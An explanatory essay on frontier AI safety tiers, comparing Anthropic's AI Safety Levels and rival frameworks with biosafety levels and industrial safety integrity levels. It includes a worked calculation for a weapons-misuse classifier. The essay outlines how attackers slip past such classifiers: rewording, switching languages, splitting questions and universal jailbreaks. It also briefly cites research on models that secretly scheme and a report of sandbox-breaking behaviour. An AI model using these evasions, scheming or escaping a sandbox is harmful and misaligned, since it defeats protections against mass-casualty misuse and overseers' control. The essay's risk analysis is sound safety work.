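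University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that institutions with NIH funding for work on engineered DNA and similar molecules must follow the agency's guidelines. Some experiments need approval from both NIH and the local biosafety committee before they start. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* extends the guidelines to all such research at the institutions NIH supports, including privately funded projects. However, the guidelines don't cover organisations that take no NIH money for this work, and each committee belongs to the institution whose experiments it approves. So although biosafety has a public scale and a second decision-maker, there is often no outside inspector.

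### WHO's move away from fixed levels

WHO first published its laboratory manual in 1983, and many countries base their own rules on it. In the fourth edition, published in December 2020, WHO abandoned what it called the "conventional equation of pathogen risk group and biosafety level".

One reason was that laboratory methods had become safer. Tests that detect a germ's genetic material had largely replaced growing it, which is far riskier, so the organism was a weaker guide to the danger of the work. Another reason was cost, since some laboratories have too few staff or no reliable electricity, and a fixed package of measures can use up money that would reduce more risk elsewhere. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* presents case-by-case assessment as a way to give more people access to tests and research without making the work less safe.

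The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* kept stronger and weaker grades of protection but stopped deriving them from the organism alone. Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) describes the edition as discarding both risk groups and biosafety levels. But ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches the old BSL-2 and BSL-3 material to a chapter on "heightened control measures", and BSL-4 to "maximum containment measures". The US manual kept its four levels that year, although CDC also calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle.

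Anthropic introduced its levels almost three years later, using the approach WHO had given up. WHO's objection applies to them too. If safeguards depend only on what a model can do, they will be too strict for some uses and too weak for others. A model that can provide detailed information about viruses poses less risk when only a few vetted vaccine researchers can use it than when it is on a public website. A less capable model may need stricter safeguards than its level requires if a customer lets it operate machinery. Anthropic partly allowed for this in its 2024 plans, which included vetting certain partners for trustworthiness and adjusting safeguards accordingly.

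WHO's case-by-case risk assessment is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A biosafety officer can read the protocol, inspect the bench and meet the staff, while a developer does not know what most of its users will do. WHO recommends caution when such facts are missing, and grading a model by its abilities is one way to be cautious. Case-by-case assessment also leaves more to the assessor's discretion, and WHO expects results to vary considerably between laboratories. This is a greater problem when a company assesses its own product and a strict answer would cost it sales. The approach works best for deployments with known customers and tasks, but a minimum safety level based on the model's abilities still makes sense for release to the general public.

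### Was the analogy meant literally?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that these criticisms take it too literally. Anthropic described its levels only as "inspired by" biosafety levels, and called the underlying principle "proportional protection", meaning that safeguards grow with the potential risk. A developer needs some way to put little effort into safeguards for a chess program and a great deal into safeguards for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Familiar levels make this easy to explain, whether or not a model resembles a virus. By October 2024 Anthropic was also borrowing ideas from other industries, including the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

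The reply is a convincing defence of graded levels. It does less to justify the safeguards at each level, because proportionality only requires ASL-4 to be stricter than ASL-3, which doesn't show whether ASL-3 is strict enough. Biologists can check their precautions against decades of recorded laboratory infections, but Anthropic had no comparable record for frontier models when it wrote its first policy in 2023.

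## How do capability tiers work, and what has become of them?

Under a capability tier, if a model may have a dangerous ability, its developer must apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic used this rule for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from September 2023 until February 2026. It still tests its models against capability thresholds, but it no longer lists in advance the safeguards that more capable models will need.

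### From a threat to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last policy before the 2026 rewrite, describes the whole procedure. For example, a model reached the *CBRN-3* threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

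The procedure starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might do harm, how they would do it, what would result and what currently stops them. For CBRN-3, the threat might come from a small group who can follow written instructions but cannot work out why an experiment has failed. A model that can find the fault in their experiment might remove the main obstacle, whereas one that repeats a textbook gives them little that a library would not.

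The threshold describes the help a model could give with that obstacle, which is an ability that can be tested. It doesn't specify a test score, so someone still has to decide which results would show that a model has that ability.

Full testing is slow, so Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard after six months of improvements in how people use and fine-tune models, or after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, if Anthropic doubled its training compute and found a method that got twice as much from it, effective compute would rise fourfold and the new model would need the full assessment.

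Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, which developers call *elicitation*. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could otherwise pass. A determined user might trick it into answering, and a thief with a copy of the model could train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore tested versions without the safety training. It also considered what attackers could gain from expert prompts, extra software tools and further training.

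The tests for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included long virology tasks, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and *uplift trials*, which measure how much better people do at a task when the model helps them.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If the company could not make a good case that the model was, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

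A model that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold needed both ASL-3 standards. The Deployment Standard required Anthropic to build several layers of defence and have people try to break through them. These tests had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic set no pass mark for the tests because the right one would depend on how well it could monitor the model and how fast it could repair a breach.

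The Security Standard covered theft by criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others, but not by state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work to meet the standard.

If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or substituting a weaker model. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model or, when the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the Security Standard.

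### Three years of revisions

In the first version of the policy (2023), an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

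Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used the levels only for safeguards and split them into security and deployment standards. A capability threshold might require only one of the two. For instance, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed the ASL-3 Security Standard but not necessarily the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold.

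In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests early, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This weakens the case for numbered levels, because a model may be good at biology and poor at AI research, and a single number for the whole model would hide the difference.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which reported the model's test results, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3. The activation was a precaution, because Anthropic had not established that the model gave such help.

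That same month, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but the change shows how easily a company that writes its own standard can alter it shortly before having to meet it.

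### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the rewrite, credits the old scheme with pushing the company to build better classifiers and encouraging other developers to adopt similar policies. But it also says that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected and that governments acted slowly.

Anthropic also doubted it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND has defined five grades of security for model weights and described the fifth, which should stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

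Instead it separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It treats its own plans as achievable whatever competitors do, while the recommendations to industry are stricter and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. The rewrite also introduced two kinds of document:

- A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals with target dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic aimed to find ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, ahead of a target of January 2027.
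- A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the danger that remains after the safeguards, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on models that might act against their developer's wishes is an argument in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

Anthropic no longer holds to its original promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's fuller argument is that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

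The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly and in advance. He still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make trust and coordination between developers and governments harder. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but the company already had competitors in 2023. If the promise depended on what competitors did, the first policy should have made that clear.

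Anthropic still makes a narrower commitment to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic can also choose to pause in other circumstances.

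### What role do the levels still have?

The ninth version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and includes a short appendix on ASLs. Anthropic still uses the term for the safeguards on its existing models, and its plans include "ASL-3 protections" as a minimum that it will maintain or improve. For more capable future models, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and would rather specify what a developer must argue and which kinds of attacker the argument must cover.

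The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show the difference. Anthropic's system cards call them *CB-1*, for help with known weapons, and *CB-2*, for help with new ones. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred leading specialists. The table compares both thresholds with their nearest equivalents in the 2025 policy, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

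| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in 2025 | CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical training | CBRN-4: substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| Safeguards in 2025 | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined |
| Threshold in July 2026 | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | CB-2: a substitute for rare experts |
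| Anthropic's own plan in July 2026 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Its recommendation to industry in July 2026 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five grades |

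The last column shows the largest change. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a model that could help develop new weapons would need a higher level of safeguards. Its own 2026 plan for such a model extends the existing level to more subjects. The tougher requirement has moved to the recommendations, which are not binding.

A defender of the change could point out that it removed no actual safeguard, since ASL-4 was only a name in 2025. A strong argument may also protect better than a list of controls that attackers have learned to avoid. But an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a list they can go through item by item, because judging it takes expertise and access to the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide.

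In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the July models were already past an early-warning threshold.

### The latest chemical and biological determinations

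Through 2026, Anthropic repeatedly judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though its confidence about CB-2 varied. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, it called ruling out CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

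The September decision rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence. The model fell short because it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and was poor at judging how reliable its own technical advice was.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some results from the system card. Specialists worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with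 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have led to a different one. This matters because the policy depends on recognising when a model reaches the threshold. If each model is only slightly better than the last, and nobody has defined the threshold in advance, the company can keep concluding that the newest model falls just short of it.

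However, Anthropic has acted before a model clearly crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels that would track how far a model reduces particular obstacles to making a weapon. Such levels could make early action depend less on the company's discretion, but someone would have to define and test each one.

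The protections now differ between users of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser biology safeguards. The model needs protection because of its abilities, but the strength of that protection also depends on the user, much as a laboratory's precautions depend on the planned work as well as the organism.

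### How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide their tiers?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first policy. Both set separate thresholds for each kind of danger instead of numbering models or safeguards on a single scale. This avoids the difficulty Anthropic had when it tried to group different abilities into levels.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two tiers, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at Critical could open new ones. In biology and chemistry, High meant giving meaningful help to people with basic training who wanted to create a known threat, so it resembled CB-1. Critical resembled CB-2, since it included helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covered a model that, if connected to laboratory equipment, could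 carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used Critical Capability Levels. It had one level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no separate level for new weapons. The company also set "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to give warning before a model reached one.

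| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; early work on misaligned AI |
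| Tiers | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for each other danger | Two for each danger | One for each kind of misuse, two for AI research |
| What a tier triggers | The company's planned safeguards, with stricter recommendations to the industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Security against theft, and a reviewed safety case before release |

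OpenAI's Critical tier applied before release because a thief can steal a model during development, and a model can cause damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required a pause in training when security fell short.

### Is capability the right trigger?

The calculation for the pressure vessel depended on how often the pressure would rise, which the plant's owner could estimate from experience. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often people will try to build a weapon with a new model's help, and collecting one would require waiting until people had tried. A developer can, however, test whether the model has the ability to help before releasing it.

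The developer also doesn't need a list of uses. Someone might seek dangerous help in a chat window, through a programming tool or in an app another company has built on the model. A threshold that applies to the model covers all three, as well as products nobody has thought of yet.

A capability threshold also accounts for the risk of theft, because tests on a model without safety training give an estimate of the capabilities a thief would get. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a margin for improvements a thief might make in the months after testing.

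The usual reply is that risk depends on more than capability. For a model's help to result in a weapon, somebody must want to build it, get past the safeguards, and have the materials and skills for everything the model can't do. A model that answers a question also adds less danger if a freely available model already answers it equally well. Risk depends on who has access too, and Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos.

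Anthropic has partly accepted this reply. Its July 2026 policy uses the term "capability or usage threshold", and the threshold for misaligned AI depends on what a system can do, how heavily people rely on it and how much access they give it. Anthropic also considers abilities, threats and safeguards together in its Risk Reports. This approach is closer to how an engineer thinks about risk, although the policy doesn't set a tolerable frequency of catastrophe.

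The two sides disagree less about using capability to rule danger out. A model that cannot help with a weapon poses no danger of that kind, however many malicious people use it and however weak its safeguards are. But high capability does not show that a model is dangerous, because good safeguards may keep it safe. Anthropic ran into this limit in biology. Once its models passed most of the quick tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

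## Can an integrity level be calculated for a frontier model's safeguard?

The SIL formula can produce a level for an AI safeguard, but for a classifier that blocks help with weapons, that level depends on guesses about attackers. The formula also treats their attempts like pressure surges in a vessel, even though attackers look for weak points.

### The same SIL as any other black box?

Braband and Schäbe argue that an AI system with a safety task should get its SIL the same way as any other black box. Its internals matter later, when someone has to show that it meets the level. Engineers normally leave software out of the random failure rate, but Braband and Schäbe give the AI a share of the permitted failures because a trained system makes some wrong decisions even when nothing has broken.

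A SIL 1 function, for example, may fail in up to 1 in 10 demands. They allot half of that 0.1 to the hardware and half to the AI, and then split the AI's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α, set at 0.025, is the rate of dangerous misclassification. The system estimated an average and a spread from a limited sample, and γ, set at 0.0125, is the chance that the true value of either lies outside its margin of error.

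This only works if the training data represent what the system will encounter in use and developers can calculate the error rate accurately. The example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Braband and Schäbe posed a version with two measurements and an unknown pattern as an open research challenge. A weapons classifier has a harder task, because it has to sort whole conversations.

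Ladkin (2024) is more doubtful in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, which covers AI in aircraft and cars rather than language models. He notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but engineers disagree about using it for safety. Ladkin disagrees with Braband and Schäbe less than it seems, because they explain how to find the level a function needs, while he doubts that anyone can use the standard's techniques to show that a neural network has reached it.

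According to international guidance on AI in safety systems, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), developers can show that a model meets safety requirements if a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. Without one, they will find it hard. No law relates the wording of a question to the damage its answer could do in the way that physics relates the pressure in a vessel to its temperature.

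Feakins and colleagues call AI Safety Levels a "potential analogue" of SILs, but they do not propose that developers calculate a SIL for a model. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they mention long-standing reservations about SILs. They want to borrow the idea of a shared standard, and that part of the analogy holds even if a SIL can't be calculated. Carmakers can all follow ISO 26262, while each AI developer writes its own levels, so they suggest industry standards for the individual hazards behind those levels.

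### Does IEC 61508 rule out AI above SIL 1?

The current edition's software part, IEC 61508-3, has a table of design techniques with one row on AI, marked "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, read the row as covering AI in general and conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They explain that AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. In the Analog Devices blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer reads the row the same way and adds that the standard neither recommends nor discourages AI at SIL 1.

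But the row's label is "Artificial intelligence / fault correction". The standard's explanatory entry describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults, or supports maintenance and supervision. The next row concerns dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself after a fault. Braband and Schäbe therefore take the AI row to mean something like a program that notices a dead sensor and changes the controller to work without it. They argue that a neural network that does the controlling itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

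The narrower reading fits the wording better. A committee can word an entry more generally, as in the railway software standard EN 50716, where the row is called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because developers may still use the technique if they justify it. But the narrower reading gives the developer of a large neural network little help, because the difficulties that Sovrano and Masetti list apply to such a network whatever the row was meant to cover, and an assessor would still ask for evidence.

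IEC's draft of the third edition's general part divides AI into three technology classes, based on how far developers can satisfy existing safety standards. The draft applies to class I, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it says only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A large language model seems more likely to be in class III than class I.

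Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's list of significant changes to the software part does not mention the AI row. The companion specification may take longer, because its volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### A misuse classifier, worked through

Suppose a developer runs a classifier that should block any request for help with a weapon capable of mass casualties. All the inputs here are invented:

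- People make 0.5 serious attempts a year to get such help.
- If the classifier does not block an attempt, it has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe.
- The tolerable frequency is one catastrophe in 100,000 years.

Without the classifier, there would be a catastrophe every 20 years on average. The calculation is the same as for the pressure vessel:

required probability of failure = 0.00001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0002

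The classifier may miss at most 1 attempt in 5,000, which is SIL 3. If the developer follows Braband and Schäbe and reserves half of this allowance for ordinary breakdowns, such as a server that skips the check, the classifier itself may miss only 1 in 10,000.

The required level depends heavily on the guesses. If an unblocked attempt had a 1% chance of success, SIL 2 would be enough, but at 50% the classifier would need SIL 4. Nobody has the records needed to choose between those two figures.

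Demonstrating the result would also be difficult. To be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than 1 attempt in 5,000, testers would need to run it on about 15,000 representative attempts with no misses. At one real attempt every two years, collecting that many would take 30,000 years, so testers would have to write their own and hope that they resembled real ones.

Operating experience is no substitute. Braband and Schäbe cite a scheme that requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A chatbot service with thousands of servers could accumulate those hours quickly, but almost none of them would include a serious attempt at misuse, so they would provide little evidence that the classifier can stop someone trying to make a weapon.

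### Fifty attempts a year

Now suppose there are 50 serious attempts a year and everything else stays the same. The required probability of failure becomes 0.00001 ÷ (50 × 0.1) = 0.000002, or one miss in 500,000 attempts. That is five times stricter than the strictest value in the SIL 4 band.

But an engineer would object that this is the wrong measure, because a function that acts 50 times a year is in high-demand operation, for which IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour. One unblocked attempt in ten succeeds, so the developer can tolerate 0.0001 unblocked attempts a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3.

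So the same classifier needs either SIL 3 or something beyond SIL 4, even though both figures allow one unblocked attempt in 10,000 years. The results differ because the hourly measure leaves out the number of attempts. That measure suits a part that works every time until it breaks, such as the brake on the rotating blade, where it hardly matters how often the operator lifts the cover.

A classifier, by contrast, fails on certain inputs, perhaps a request in a rare dialect or one that looks like chemistry homework, and it does so from its first day in service. If more people make attempts, it receives more of those inputs.

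For example, a classifier that misses 1 attempt in 5,000 lets one through every 10,000 years if there are 0.5 attempts a year, which meets its target. At 50 attempts a year, the same classifier lets one through every 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The expected rate of catastrophe rises from one every 100,000 years to one every 1,000.

The hourly target is correct, but a developer who sees "SIL 3" both times might conclude that the old classifier is still good enough, when it falls short by a factor of 100. The relevant design target for a classifier is the one per attempt, which at 50 attempts a year is outside the range of the SIL scale.

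### What retrying does

The calculation has so far treated each attempt as a single request. Someone who is serious about building a weapon will not give up after one refusal. If each try has an independent 0.0002 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The table again uses 0.5 attempts a year and a 10% chance that an unblocked attempt ends in catastrophe. Only the number of tries per attempt changes.

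| Tries per attempt | Chance that at least one gets through | Average time between catastrophes | Level achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 100,000 years | SIL 3 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10,000 years | SIL 2 |
| 100 | 2% | 1,000 years | SIL 1 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 110 years | None |
| 10,000 | 86% | 23 years | None |

To meet the original target against someone who makes 1,000 attempts, the classifier could miss only about 1 in 5 million attempts. The developer can instead limit the number of attempts, for instance by closing an account after ten blocked requests, though this helps only until the person opens another account.

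These figures still assume that the tries are independent, which real ones are not. If someone sends the same request 1,000 times, the classifier will probably make the same decision each time, so repeating it barely improves their chance of getting through. An attacker who learns from each refusal does much better. They can change a suspicious word, switch to another language or split the question into innocent-looking parts, so the hundredth try may be far more likely to work than the first. Once a try works, it will probably work again, including for anyone who reads about it on a forum. A universal jailbreak can quickly raise the chance of getting through from 0.0002 to nearly 1.

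Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. If there are 5,000 ways to disguise a dangerous request and the classifier recognises all but one, testers who pick disguises at random will correctly measure a failure rate of 0.0002, which looks like SIL 3. But an attacker who has found the remaining disguise will get through every time.

Developers can also study successful attacks and retrain the classifier, whereas it is too late to fix a valve once the vessel has burst. But each update changes the classifier that the testers measured. Guidance adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that continuous improvement undermines the evidence for a system's safety, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what people rigorously tested.

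Under the IEC 61508 draft, analysts should consider malicious acts when they look for hazards, but the draft sets no further requirements for dealing with such acts and refers readers to separate security standards. It offers no method for converting an attacker's skill into a probability of failure. A misuse classifier falls under both safety cases and security cases, which Feakins and colleagues note have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to combine them.

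### Which assumptions fail?

A SIL calculation starts from a known function. The engineers could specify that the blade must stop within one second. "Block help with catastrophic weapons" is much vaguer, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question about a virus. The guidance adopted in India lists the lack of an advance specification as one of the problems in verifying AI.

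The calculation also needs a fairly stable rate of demands. A stuck relief valve does not make pressure rise more often in a vessel, but attackers respond to the safeguard itself. If a jailbreak appears online, more people may try to misuse the model just as the classifier becomes worse at stopping them. Multiplying the long-run average rate of demands by the safeguard's average probability of failure would then understate the danger.

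The calculation also assumes that the harm has a limit. Suppose the catastrophe in the invented example were ten times worse and the developer wanted to keep the expected harm the same. The tolerable frequency would fall to once in a million years, and the classifier would need SIL 4. If the catastrophe were 100 times worse, no SIL would be enough. Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". No finite reduction in probability would then make the risk tolerable.

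They suggest the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, under which a company can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A company can use this principle to make a decision only if somebody first puts a finite value on the benefit of reducing the risk.

Finally, the risk graph and the ASIL table both assign a lower level when people can avert the harm. A driver may be able to hold the wheel against a steering fault, but the victims of a released pathogen have no comparable control. Lack of control should raise the level, yet in the misuse case the ASIL table rates a mass-casualty attack ASIL A, its lowest level. Severity and controllability are in their worst classes, S3 and C3, but exposure reflects how often an ordinary driver meets a situation, and 0.5 serious attempts a year across an entire service would be E1 at most.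 The class numbers add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A. The committee designed the table for road crashes, and S3 does not distinguish one death from a million.

None of this refutes Braband and Schäbe's argument for the systems they had in mind. Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. The function is clear, staff can count the requests, an error harms one patient at a time, and a nurse may notice it. An analyst could set a SIL for that function. The hospital could also use a solution Braband and Schäbe recommend, a simple conventional system that checks the AI's decisions and blocks dangerous ones. Here, a few lines of code can reject any dose above a fixed maximum.

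A developer worried about weapons has no such simple check, because the difficult part is recognising a dangerous answer, and the classifier that does this is itself an AI.

### What is worth keeping?

The most useful thing to take from a SIL calculation is its starting point, a stated limit on tolerable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI companies did not appear to have such limits, although other industries do. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear industry treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

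Without a limit on acceptable risk, even a measured improvement is hard to judge. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The work reduced scheming at least tenfold, from over 10% to under 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm the remaining cases could cause and how much harm people will accept.

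Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They recommend that companies set a risk limit, use it to work out which capabilities would need which safeguards, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but the company could still bias the estimates. In the invented example, changing one guess from 10% to 1% lowers the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 2, and an outsider would struggle to prove the guess wrong. This is one reason to use the limit to inform the decision rather than settle it.

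The other part worth keeping is a failure target for each safeguard, which Anthropic's ASL-3 outline lacked. The developer in the example could divide its 0.0002 among three safeguards. Identity checks might let through 1 attacker in 10, the classifier 1 in 50 and staff who monitor conversations 1 in 10 (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002). To allow for retries and learning, each figure should describe whole attacks by skilled people with a fixed amount of time, not single requests.

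Such targets are easier to test. Showing that the classifier stops 49 attacks in 50 would take about 150 expert attacks, all unsuccessful, which is expensive but far more practical than 15,000. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates may understate the risk, however, because someone clever enough to fool the classifier may also know how to avoid the monitoring staff. Testers would therefore have to take the attacks that beat one safeguard and try them on the next.

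## Should the level rise with the number of users?

A model gets the same capability tier whether a thousand vetted testers or a billion members of the public use it. The number of users matters for harms that happen one conversation at a time, because a failure too rare for the testers to notice could hurt people every day in a public service. For catastrophic misuse, who has access matters more than the number of users.

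### Exposure for one car and for a million

An ASIL doesn't rise with the number of users, although exposure is one of its three inputs. In ISO 26262, exposure means how often one vehicle encounters the dangerous situation, such as an icy road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) tells analysts to ignore how many vehicles have the system and to assume that every vehicle has it. A carmaker therefore can't claim a lower exposure class because it fits the feature only to its luxury models, and a best-selling car doesn't get a higher class.

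Keeping the level the same regardless of the number of users makes sense if the aim is to protect each driver. The buyer of a rare sports car needs working brakes as much as the buyer of a popular hatchback.

The number of accidents still depends on the size of the fleet. The ASIL D target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour for each car. If each car is driven 400 hours a year, a fleet of a million cars that meets the target could have up to four such failures a year, and a fleet of 1,000 that meets it would have at most one every 250 years. The pressure-vessel calculation also covers a single vessel, however many the company owns.

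### Schemes that count the total

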